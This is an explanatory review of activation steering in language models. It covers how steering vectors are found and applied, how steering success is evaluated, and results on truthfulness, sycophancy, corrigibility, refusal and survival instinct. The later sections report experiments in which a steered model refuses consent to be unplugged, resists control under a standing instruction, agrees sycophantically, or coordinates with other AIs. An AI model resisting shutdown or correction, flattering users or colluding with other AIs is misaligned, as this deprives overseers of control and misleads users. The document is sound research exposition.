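# Which Kinds of Concepts Can Be Steered Through a Language Model's Activations

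## What does it mean to steer a concept inside a language model?

Representation engineering is a family of techniques for controlling a language model through the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into an answer. A researcher finds the pattern in those numbers that goes with a concept, such as honesty, French or the Golden Gate Bridge, and makes it stronger or weaker. By contrast, prompting changes the model's input, and fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, changes its weights, the numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activation steering is the form of representation engineering that acts while the model runs. It needs no retraining, and the user can switch it off at any moment.

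In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) use "concept" to mean any feature that a human can understand, such as a behaviour, a task, an entity, a piece of knowledge or a personality trait. Researchers have tried to steer all of these, with very uneven results.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) traces steering to image generators, in which moving an internal point along a fixed direction changed a facial expression, and to a single "sentiment neuron" that Radford and others found in a text model in 2017. Holding that neuron at a chosen value pushed the text towards the matching sentiment. The version for modern language models dates from 2023, when Turner and others subtracted the internal numbers for one prompt (such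 as "Hate") from those for its opposite ("Love") and added the difference to the internal numbers for new inputs.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting list of numbers, its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that turns up often in this field). In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, then works on each token separately. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write the update for one token's list x at layer k roughly like this:

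x′(k) = x(k) + Attention(Norm(x(k)))

x(k+1) = x′(k) + MLP(Norm(x′(k)))

Norm rescales the numbers to a standard size. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. It picks the next token, appends it to the input, and repeats the process.

An activation is the list that the model computes for one token at one layer. The plus signs in the two equations matter most for steering, because they mean that the attention step and the MLP each add to the list instead of overwriting it. The running total is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it. Wehner and colleagues compare it to a program's working memory. Whatever a researcher adds to the residual stream at layer 16 is still there at layer 17, and later layers use it as they would use the model's own additions. Some methods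 act on smaller parts, such as the output of one attention head, but the residual stream is the most common target.

An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, where d is in the thousands for current models. To steer a concept, a researcher first works out how the model encodes it in that space, usually describing the encoding with a single vector, called the steering vector. The researcher then uses this vector to alter the activations on new inputs.

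### Three ways to find the vector

Most work starts from contrastive pairs, two inputs or answers that differ in whether they show the concept. For honesty, one might put the same question to the model twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. The researcher runs both versions, records the activations at a chosen layer, and does this for many questions. If a⁺ stands for an activation with the concept and a⁻ for one without it, the difference-in-means vector over n pairs is

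v = (1/n) Σ a⁺ − (1/n) Σ a⁻

Subtraction tends to cancel everything the two halves of a pair share (topic, length, wording of the question) and should leave the concept. How well this works depends on the pairs. If the honest answer is always labeled A, the vector will contain "letter A" as well as honesty, so careful experimenters shuffle the letters. The vector will also contain any trait that usually accompanies honesty in the examples, and shuffling can't remove it.

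A language model can write the examples. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 12B write 500 responses that showed a trait such as joy or evil. For the negative side, they used either 500 responses showing the opposite trait or 500 texts that the model under study produced from an empty prompt. They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of each response before taking the difference.

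Instead of subtracting the mean of one set of activations from the mean of the other, one can train a probe, a classifier that tells the two sets apart, and use its weights as the vector. One can also use the first principal component of the differences between pairs, which is the direction along which those differences vary most. Wehner and colleagues report a comparison by Im and Li that favours difference-in-means for moving activations from where examples without the concept lie to where examples with it lie. A probe gives a direction but no distance to move, and the direction of greatest variation may differ from the direction between the two sets.

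Output optimisation searches for a vector that makes the model produce the outputs a researcher wants. The researcher picks prompts and target outputs, freezes the model's weights, and adds a trial vector to the activations. Gradient descent then adjusts the vector until a score, such as the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, stops improving. Early attempts fitted a separate vector to each sentence, and those vectors did not carry over to other inputs. Later methods average such vectors or train one vector on many examples at once. The advantage of output optimisation is that it targets the desired effect directly, but for the same reason the vector it finds may not resemble the model's own encoding of the concept.

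The remaining method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find directions without starting from a chosen concept. An SAE is a separate network that learns to expand each of a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuild the activation from that list. Each entry in the list corresponds to a direction in activation space, and these directions are the SAE's features. The design is based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. The long, sparse list is meant to separate these overlapping features.

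Someone still has to find out what each feature means, by reading the texts on which it is most active or by turning it up and watching the output. These two checks can disagree: Durmus and others found that the contexts in which a feature is active do not always predict its effect. There is also no guarantee that a wanted concept is on the list. An engineer may look for honesty among the features and not find it. (For tasks there is yet another source, the function vector, which researchers take from attention heads while the model works through examples.)

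### Adding a vector and removing a direction

With a vector in hand, the simplest intervention is addition. If h is an activation in the residual stream, steering replaces it:

h ← h + αv

The number α is the coefficient. A larger α pushes harder towards the concept, and a negative one pushes away from it. To take a concept out altogether, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along v:

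h ← h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

Here h · v is the dot product (multiply matching entries and sum), and v · v is the squared length of v. If v has length one, v · v equals 1 and the division can be dropped. Nguyen and colleagues use this simpler form and call it directional ablation.

A two-dimensional example illustrates both adding and removing a concept. Suppose the activations with the concept are (3,1) and (5,1), and those without it are (1,1) and (1,3). The means are (4,1) and (1,2), so the difference-in-means vector is (3,−1). Adding half this vector (α = 0.5) to a new activation, (2,2), gives (3.5,1.5), which is most of the way to the mean of the activations with the concept. To remove the concept from (2,2) instead, we divide its dot product with the vector, 6 − 2 = 4, by the vector's squared length, 9 + 1 = 10. We then subtract 0.4 times the vector, which gives (0.8,2.4).

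Addition moves every activation by the same amount, wherever it started. With the same numbers and α = 1, it moves (1,2), the average without the concept, exactly onto (4,1), the average with it. But it also moves (5,1), which already showed the concept, to (8,0), further than any example reached. Similarly, Im and Li found that difference-in-means vectors can badly hurt performance on inputs that were already positive.

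Removal sets the dot product with v to zero, but the two examples without the concept have dot products of 2 and 0, an average of 1. Removal therefore overshoots slightly here, and the result differs from the average activation without the concept. With real activations the gap may be larger or smaller, and we can't determine its size from the formula alone.

Other operations rotate activations while preserving their length, multiply them by a matrix, or edit the weights to make the same change lasting. Editing activations is sometimes equivalent to editing weights. For example, adding a vector to an MLP's output is the same as changing a constant that the MLP already adds.

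### Are concepts directions?

All this arithmetic assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes a concept as a direction in activation space and the concept's intensity as the distance along that direction. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some features are linear, from a strong version, in which all are. They judge the weak version to be much better supported.

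Support for the idea that models represent concepts as directions goes back to word embeddings, which predate today's language models and in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Simple linear classifiers can also recover parts of speech, named entities, and facts about place and time from a model's activations. But Engels and others found that a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Evidence from board games is mixed. Bartoszcze and colleagues cite a game-playing network whose record of the board looked highly non-linear. Wehner and colleagues cite work by Nanda and others on Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello moves, which found that the colour of each tile was represented linearly and could be steered. At least some representations may appear non-linear because researchers looked for the wrong variable.

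Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering can work even if linearity is only approximate or local, because it needs places where a simple change to the activations has a predictable effect, and that much linearity would provide them. This seems right as a defence of steering, but it doesn't show which concepts have such places.

If adding v makes a model more truthful, that is only weak evidence that v is how the model encodes truthfulness, because many different vectors can produce the same behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give a short proof in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small pushes, the change in the model's output scores is approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of sensitivities of the outputs to the activation. If the outputs are insensitive to some vector u, so that Ju = 0, then v and v + u have the same effect. In the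 two-dimensional example, if the later layers use only the first coordinate, then (3,−1) and (3,7) have the same effect even though they point in quite different directions.

They also tested this on two small models released in 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector barely changed the classifiers' scores for the output. The average effect size was 0.119 standard deviations in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen, below the 0.2 conventionally treated as negligible. For sentiment in Llama, a difference-in-means vector and a principal-component vector pointed in substantially opposed directions (a cosine of −0.54, where −1 means exactly opposite), but the scores for their outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

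These experiments are less decisive than the proof. The random vectors had length one, and adding such a short vector in a random direction might have little effect anyway. The test also compares two steered outputs, so the gap would be small if neither vector had changed the trait much. The proof, however, covers only additions small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

Other findings point the same way, though. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that each make a model write code. Wang and Veitch found that optimised edits at randomly chosen places in a model work about as well as edits at the places where a concept is thought to be. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector built to favour correct answers and tested on Gemma 3 4B with questions about social bias and safety. The vector gave a bigger boost to whichever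 answer the model already leaned towards, even when that answer was incorrect.

A successful steering test shows that a vector has a certain effect on the inputs tested. It does not show that the vector is the model's only representation of the concept, or that the concept's name accurately describes the effect. A failed test is also inconclusive, because the method may have missed a direction that exists. For someone who only wants to know whether a concept can be steered, the effect is most of what matters, provided the tests cover enough different inputs to catch a case like the "correct answer" vector.

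### Choosing the layer, the position and the coefficient

To use a steering vector, an experimenter must choose where to apply it and how strongly. The layer matters because a model builds up its representation of a concept over successive layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) distinguishes three situations at a given layer. If the concept is not yet in the residual stream, no method can steer it there. If it is present in a non-linear form, difference-in-means fails, but an SAE feature might still work. If it lines up with the directions that determine the output, difference-in-means works. Many experimenters use a middle layer, while others build a candidate vector at every layer and keep the one that performs best on held-out prompts.

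Researchers choose token positions twice, first when they record activations and again when they change them. They can record at the last token, at the token that holds the answer, or across the whole text. They can then change activations at every token of the prompt, only at its last token, or at each new token as the model writes. Steering at more positions tends to have a stronger effect but also to do more damage to the model's other abilities. The two choices should match. Wehner and colleagues note that vectors taken from activations after an answer have less effect when applied before it.

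Taimeskhanov and colleagues have given the most careful theoretical treatment of the coefficient. They analyse a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of words and training has succeeded perfectly. They acknowledge that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a set of words, so we could learn little about honesty from the theorems alone. They then looked for the main patterns in eleven real language models, using twelve concepts that included joy, evil, medicine and mathematics, and mostly found them.

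As α grows, the probability of most words rises to a single peak and then falls. Words outside the target concept peak earlier than words inside it, so there is a useful range of α in which unwanted words become less likely while wanted ones become more likely. Beyond that range, the few words that the positive examples favour most strongly keep gaining probability at the expense of the rest.

Meanwhile the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The usual measure is cross-entropy, which is higher when predictions are worse, and for small coefficients its increase is approximately

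ΔCE ≈ ½ V α²

where V is a variance and so cannot be negative. It measures how unevenly the vector favours some words over others. Doubling a small coefficient therefore roughly quadruples the cost, and in this setting no strength is free. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was lowest at α = 0 and rose on both sides in every model they tried.

With a very large coefficient, the damage levels off because the output no longer depends on the prompt. The normalisation step rescales the activation, so once αv is much larger than everything else, only the direction of v remains. In the two-dimensional example with α = 100, the activation (2,2) becomes (302,−98), and a quite different one, (0,5), becomes (300,−95). Scaled to length one, they are about (0.95,−0.31) and (0.95,−0.30), so the difference between the two inputs has almost disappeared. In the experiments, the most probable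 next words under a coefficient of 200 included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "murderous" and "deadly" for evil.

The evidence conflicts on whether the concept itself keeps getting stronger as steering strength increases. In the theory, its total probability rises along an S-shaped curve and stays high, and the measured curves mostly agree. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) instead found that, with coefficients from 1 to 20, the expression of a trait peaked at low to moderate strength and then declined, while coherence (how well-formed and sensible the text remains, as scored by another model) fell steadily towards zero. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found a similar single peak with SAE-based steering.

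A likely explanation is that token probabilities don't always predict what the finished text will be like, because an answer can show a trait only if the text stays coherent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw some of this themselves at certain steering strengths, where the most likely next token became a dash or a full stop, the text degenerated, and the curve departed from its S shape.

The problem also occurs in newer and larger models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that, on Qwen3.6-27B, applying the same push everywhere raised cross-entropy at higher coefficients and lowered the judge's coherence scores. Two other steering rules, which shifted the activations much less, did not cause that further rise in cross-entropy.

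In practice, researchers search for the coefficient. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output visibly breaks down, then choosing the lower value that produces the most of the concept while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit. In their theorem, the position of the peak changes with the prompt, so a coefficient tuned on one set of inputs can be too weak for some new inputs and too strong for others.

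## What types of concept are there, and what counts as success for each?

The meaning of "can be steered" depends on the kind of concept, because different concepts need different tests of whether they got stronger in the model's text. A short program can check verbs for the past tense, but no such program exists for honesty, and careful readers may disagree about whether a text became more honest.

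Wehner and colleagues sort the concepts in their survey by what each one describes. They refer to six categories but describe seven, and their results table has seven rows.

| Type | Example | What the concept is a property of | Papers reporting success | Papers reporting failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural characteristics | Honesty | The model's conduct | 56 | 8 |
| Tasks | Classifying inputs | The rule that links input to output | 11 | 4 |
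| Language and style | Shakespearean English | The text as a whole | 10 | 0 |
| Knowledge and beliefs | The current year | What the model takes to be true | 9 | 1 |
| Content | Talking about weddings | The subject matter of the text | 8 | 0 |
| Values, goals and ethical principles | Utilitarian reasoning | The grounds for the model's decisions | 7 | 1 |
| Grammatical features | Verb conjugation | The form of words and sentences | 6 | 0 |

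### What the counts can't show

The table has 107 reports of success and 14 of failure, but the resulting success rate of 88% is almost certainly too high. Of the 87 papers for which the survey gives publication statistics, 60 aimed to improve a steering method, 22 to apply one, and only 3 to evaluate one. Researchers who propose a new method have much more reason to report the concepts it works on than the ones it doesn't. Wehner and colleagues make this point themselves, and add that neutral evaluations often find weaknesses that the original papers did not show.

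There are also too few papers to rank the types by how hard they are to steer. Tasks look harder than behavioural characteristics (27% of papers reported failure for the former, against 13% for the latter), but the gap would disappear if two fewer task papers had reported failure. All six grammar papers reported success, but the true failure rate could still be high. If the papers are independent, a failure rate of 39% would produce six successes in a row about one time in twenty.

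Wehner and colleagues define "success" in a companion table of individual concepts as a significant improvement over the uncontrolled model, and they presumably used the same standard here. With ten thousand test questions, a rise from 50% to 52% would qualify. A large rise would also qualify even if steering ruined the text, and only 35% of the papers reported how steering affected the model's other capabilities.

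The survey's counts are also dated. Its systematic search ended in August 2024, and the most popular models were small ones such as Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Success rates also depend heavily on whether one counts individual outputs or the results that papers report. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1.4 million steered outputs from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. They counted an output as a success only if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. Between 11% and 23% of outputs passed, depending on the model and the method. This is compatible with the survey, because Fan and colleagues included many coefficients that were too weak or too strong, whereas a paper can report success if steering works at one well-chosen setting.

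### A suitable test for each type

Success is easy to check for grammatical concepts, because a program can test whether a verb is in the past tense or a noun has the wanted gender. A program can also test for literal markers, such as a required word. However, useless text can pass these tests. One of the failures that Fan and colleagues show for the concept "response contains emojis" is only a string of emojis.

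Style is a property of the whole text, so it can't be judged from a single word. Researchers usually measure it with a classifier trained on texts with and without the style. The classifier may respond to a few surface cues, so a modern answer with some "thees" and "thous" added could score high for Shakespearean English. Content needs a similar check, plus a check that the text still answers the user's question, since a model steered toward weddings might talk about them instead of answering.

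A task is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, so the natural measure of success is accuracy on new inputs. If a vector is supposed to make a model name a country's capital, the test should cover many countries. Otherwise, a vector that only makes "Paris" more likely could be mistaken for one that triggers the task.

Showing that steering has changed a belief takes more than one changed answer. Wehner and colleagues cite work by Zou and others, who got a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. A vector could do this just by making the word "Rome" more likely. If the model now takes the new location to be true, its answers to related questions, such as which country the tower is in or how to walk there from the Colosseum, should change to match. Its answers about the Louvre should stay the same.

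A behavioural trait has to show up across situations. A model that picks the honest option in a quiz may still flatter a user about a bad business plan. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that steering vectors expressed some traits poorly, and that whether a vector carried over to a new task depended on how natural the trait was in that task, which is a reason to test traits across tasks. Values also need to be tested in varied situations, specifically decisions in which two values conflict, because a model can praise utilitarianism at length and then refuse to break a small promise to save five people.

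Steering success also depends on how narrowly researchers word the target. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests language features, sentiment and personality at three levels of detail. In one example, the broad target is autonomy, the middle one is expressing autonomy through self-directed choice, and the narrowest is using the word "self-authored". On Gemma 2 9B, a model from 2024, difference-in-means scored 3.16 out of 4 for broad personality targets but 0.05 for the narrowest ones, the same as no steering. Prompting for the narrowest targets scored 2.87. A paper could therefore report that personality is easy or impossible to steer, depending on which level it tests.

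### Concepts that belong to more than one type

A pirate persona combines style, content, conduct and belief. Words like "arr" and "matey" are style, while ships and treasure are content. Boastfulness and contempt for the law are conduct, and they should appear when the user asks about taxes as well as about sailing. A model that has fully adopted the persona would also reason as if the year were 1700 and telephones did not exist, which is a matter of belief. A vector that changes only the vocabulary would pass a test of style but fail tests of the other three, so two research groups using different tests could disagree about whether the same vector steers the persona.

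Researchers classify personas in different ways. *What Can We Actually Steer?* separates personality traits from persona archetypes and public figures because it found dispositions easier to steer than identities that depend on outside knowledge. Fan and colleagues group personas with topics as "high-level" concepts.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, seems to be a kind of conduct, but it can't be identified from agreement alone. If a user claims that 7 × 8 is 54 and the steered model agrees, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may still encode the right answer but defer to the user, steering may have damaged its arithmetic so that it now treats 54 as correct, or the vector may simply favour phrases like "Great point!", which lead to agreement. To separate these explanations, one can ask the question without the user's claim, and then with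 a different wrong claim. A sycophantic model should answer 56 in the first test and agree with the new error in the second.

In a related check, *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a sycophancy vector changed the probability that Llama 2 7B Chat assigned to truthful and false statements. The vector had almost no effect on these probabilities. Steering sycophancy therefore does not seem to have worked by steering truthfulness, at least for that vector and that old model.

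### Logit differences and steerability

For multiple-choice questions, a researcher can skip the text and read the effect from the model's scores for the two answers, called logits. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) use them to measure propensity, meaning how inclined a model is to show a trait:

m = logit(answer with the trait) − logit(answer without it)

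If we consider only the two answers, m = 0 means even odds, m = 2 means an 88% chance of the answer with the trait, and m = −2 means 12%.

Tan and colleagues measured propensity at seven coefficients, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line through the results by least squares. The slope of that line is the steerability, or how much propensity changes for each unit of coefficient. Because the seven coefficients are symmetrical around zero and their squares add up to 7, the slope is just

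s = (1/7) Σ α m(α)

A positive slope means that the vector works as intended, and a slope near zero means that it has little effect. An input is anti-steerable if its slope is negative, which means that adding the vector makes the answer with the trait less likely.

Average steerability can hide anti-steerable inputs. If a vector has a slope of 3.0 on half the inputs and −0.6 on the other half, its mean slope is 1.2, which looks decent. Suppose every input starts at even odds. A coefficient of 1 then raises the chance of the wanted answer to 95% on half the inputs and lowers it to 35% on the rest. A vector with a slope of 1.2 on every input has the same average but raises the chance to 77% every time. The second vector is much more reliable, but the difference is visible only in the slopes for individual inputs. Tan and colleagues found datasets in which almost half the inputs were anti-steerable.

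Steerability can also mislead when the effect rises and then falls. Because it is the slope of a fitted straight line, a vector that works well at a small coefficient but fails at a larger one may get a slope close to zero. The slope also depends on the vector's length, so doubling the vector doubles the slope even though the concept is the same. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) deals with this by rescaling the vectors for all seven behaviours at a given layer to the same length, and by reporting the size of each push relative to the typical size of the activations at that layer.

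Scores on multiple-choice tests also partly reflect the answer format. Tan and colleagues shuffled which letter labelled the wanted answer, yet their vectors often worked better when that answer was "Yes" or had a particular letter. Which letter worked best varied between datasets.

### Judge scores and coherence

Open-ended answers have no pair of logits to compare, so researchers usually ask another language model to rate the text. Im and Li, in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 10 how well each answer matched the target behaviour. They measured a vector's effect as the score at a coefficient of +1 minus the score at −1.

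Steered text needs a score for coherence as well as one for the concept, because strong steering can garble the text, and the judge may mistake garbled text for the target concept. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives the example of a judge that scores nonsense as hallucination. Some papers split coherence into fluency and relevance to the user's request, since a model can write fluent sentences that don't address the request.

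One can then combine the scores so that a high one can't make up for a terrible one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, rate concept expression C, relevance I and fluency F as 0, 1 or 2, and take the harmonic mean:

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any score is 0

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer that shows the concept in fluent prose but ignores the question (2, 0, 2) gets 0, although the ordinary average of its scores is 1.33.

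Fan and colleagues instead have the judge label each output as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer makes sense). These labels make it clear whether to raise or lower the coefficient. Fan and colleagues also drop every prompt-concept pair for which the unsteered answer already passes. For example, a request to summarise an academic paper will produce a formal tone anyway, so steering should get no credit for it.

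All of this relies on the judge, and Wehner and colleagues warn that language models are biased and sometimes inaccurate in this role. Fan and colleagues compared their judge's labels with those of human annotators on 600 outputs and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is reassuring for concepts such as emojis and explicit warnings. I expect lower agreement on honesty, which their check doesn't cover, because identifying a lie requires knowing the truth.

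### Demands for stricter tests

Pres and colleagues argued in 2024 that the field had overstated its successes because it tested them poorly. They want researchers to test steering on open-ended text, account for the model's confidence, use measures that can be compared across behaviours, and compare the results with a suitable baseline.

They argue for testing with open-ended text using an example about corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change or correct it. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat a standing instruction to resist control, added a corrigibility vector, and asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. When given two options, it chose "Yes, I authorize this change". When asked the same question without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation. This single example shows only that the two formats can give different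 results. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes multiple choice as still the dominant way to evaluate steering.

Confidence matters because one sampled answer can hide a large change in the model's probabilities. Pres and colleagues steered the model towards myopia, a preference for short-term rewards, and asked it to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. Steering made myopic answers much more likely, although the sampled answer was to wait. None of the ten most likely next words was myopic before steering. Afterwards, "immediate" and "latter" (the patient choice) each had a probability of 0.39, and "shorter" and "short" together had another 0.16, so a second sample could easily have given the opposite answer.

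When discussing how to compare behaviours, they criticise an early experiment by Turner and others, which measured steering towards weddings by counting words such as "bride" and "honeymoon". Counting words works for a topic, but nobody can list the words that would indicate corrigibility, and a poor list would make a behaviour look harder to steer than it is.

The paper's own evaluation method uses 50 open-ended prompts, each with one continuation that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. It measures how steering changes the likelihood of each, focusing on cases where the unsteered model favours the wrong continuation. For truthfulness, a method that shifts the outputs of selected attention heads worked as intended. In the hardest quarter of cases, true continuations gained 0.08 in normalised log-likelihood and false ones lost 0.08. The myopia vector made far-sighted continuations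 less likely by 0.05, but it also made myopic ones less likely by 0.02, which a single score for the gap between the two would have hidden.

Because GPT-4 wrote the continuations, the test measures how Llama 2 rates another model's text. Pres and colleagues concede that this only partly meets their own demand for open-ended generation. Judge scores on the model's own answers come closer to meeting it, but require trusting the judge.

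Pres and colleagues compare steering with the unsteered model, but a user could also just ask the model for the concept. Later work by Yang and colleagues therefore includes a prompting baseline, in which a language model turns each concept into a short instruction. On two Gemma 2 models from 2024, no activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than this baseline without doing more damage elsewhere.

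Raj counts steering as successful only if it also keeps damage to the model's other abilities within a limit. He sets a maximum loss, such as 1 percentage point on each of three tests of knowledge and reasoning, and picks the coefficient with the largest behavioural gain within that limit. He then repeats the measurements on new questions with the same coefficient. Across four models from 2023 and 2024 and seven behaviours, the gains on the new questions closely tracked the original ones, but the losses stayed within the limit less reliably. With a limit of 1 point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both kept their gain and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5.

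Some of the failures at the 1-point budget may be due to noise, because Raj requires the lower end of the confidence interval to stay within that budget and each test had at most 1,500 new questions. Even settings that passed could harm abilities outside the three tests, and their effects carried over unevenly to open-ended text.

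## Can conduct such as honesty, refusal and sycophancy be steered?

Researchers have tried to steer conduct more often than any other type of concept, partly because they hope to make models safer. They often succeed, but the results vary widely between behaviours, and a vector that works on multiple-choice questions may do nothing in ordinary conversation. Even the main 2026 studies used small models from 2023 and 2024, so their numbers don't describe today's largest models.

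### Making answers more truthful

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known early method. It tested LLaMA 7B, a small model that Meta released that year, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe that read the model's activations was about 40 percentage points more accurate at telling true answers from false ones than the model was at writing true answers. This gap motivated the method, since pushing the activations towards the "true" side might improve the model's answers if it already encoded the difference.

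Inference-time intervention acts on attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside each attention step. Li and colleagues joined each question to its true and false answers, recorded every head's output at the last token, and trained a separate probe for each head. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best one classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly. They kept the heads with the most accurate probes and, at every new token, added this to each one's output:

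α σ θ

Here θ is the direction from a head's average output for false answers to its average output for true ones, and α is the strength of the push. The standard deviation σ measures how much the head's outputs vary along θ, so a head with more variable outputs gets a bigger push. They chose 48 heads and α = 15 after searching over both settings.

A model could be perfectly truthful by answering "I have no comment" to everything, so the main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. Steering raised this score from 30.5% to 43.5% in LLaMA 7B, from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, and from 51.5% to 74.0% in Vicuna, another fine-tuned version. Vicuna's share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%. This implies that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, so some of the gain in truthfulness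 probably came from giving fewer informative answers.

The results depended on which direction was used. In a separate comparison on LLaMA 7B, a random direction gave 31.2%, the probe's weights gave 34.8%, and the difference between the means gave 42.3%. But steering did not beat prompting. Putting example questions with true answers into the prompt gave 49.5%, and adding steering to that gave 51.4%. In that experiment, steering hardly changed accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, from 25.7% to 25.9%, even though the written answers improved.

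Li and colleagues also tried the same directions and settings on other question sets. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which contains real Google queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on the trivia set TriviaQA. The vectors had therefore picked up more than the quirks of TruthfulQA. They still covered only a narrow part of honesty, since a model can repeat a misconception without any intention to mislead. (Work on truth directions asks something else, namely how a model encodes whether a factual statement is true.)

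### Seven behaviours in Llama 2

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) extended steering to seven behaviours that matter for AI safety. Contrastive activation addition gives the model each multiple-choice question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. It computes a difference-in-means vector from the activations at the answer letter, then adds that vector to the residual stream at every token after the user's prompt.

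They built the vectors from 290 to 1,000 questions per behaviour, scaled them to a common size, and tested each on 50 new questions. For free text they removed the answer options, or in the case of sycophancy wrote new questions by hand, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 0 to 10. These are the results for Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13, with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1:

| Behaviour | Choice, −1 | Choice, 0 | Choice, +1 | Free text, −1 | Free text, 0 | Free text, +1 |
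|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Myopia | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

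The "choice" columns give the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. Steering worked most clearly on corrigibility, with large changes in the right direction on both tests. It changed refusal strongly in multiple choice but not at all in free text. Adding the sycophancy vector made the model choose sycophantic answers less often but write more sycophantic text. Panickssery and colleagues say that the scores GPT-4 gave moved the right way for all seven behaviours, but the refusal scores were flat, and subtracting the vector for coordination with other AIs slightly increased that behaviour.

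The free-text scores for "survival instinct" run in the opposite direction from the name. Panickssery and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to give a 10 for clear willingness to be turned off. In one published example, the model invites the user to unplug it when the vector is added and refuses consent when the vector is subtracted. The multiple-choice scores are probably reversed too, because the "positive" system prompt for this behaviour, which tells the model that it is happy to be destroyed, raised the 13B model's score. On this reading, a positive coefficient made the model more willing to be shut down.

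They also compared steering to system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, using Llama 2 13B Chat. In the multiple-choice test, steering alone scored higher than a prompt encouraging the behaviour for four of the seven behaviours. Combining the two gave the highest score for five. For hallucination, the prompt left the score almost unchanged (0.54 to 0.52), while steering raised it to 0.78. For myopia, the prompt scored 0.81 and steering 0.66. They acknowledge that better prompts might have closed some of the gaps.

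Steering reduced general ability only slightly on average, but the effect varied by vector. On a sample of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the average probability of the right answer was 0.63 without steering and ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 with it. Subtracting the hallucination vector gave the lowest figure, which is a drawback because people who want less hallucination presumably also want more correct answers.

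### Forty datasets, question by question

Averages over 50 questions can hide failures on individual ones. Tan and colleagues therefore applied contrastive activation addition to 40 datasets and looked at each question separately. Most of the datasets were 1,000-question tests that a language model had written, on topics as varied as corrigibility, interest in science, narcissism and belief in deontology. The researchers steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They built each vector from 40% of a dataset and tested it on another 50%, with coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5.

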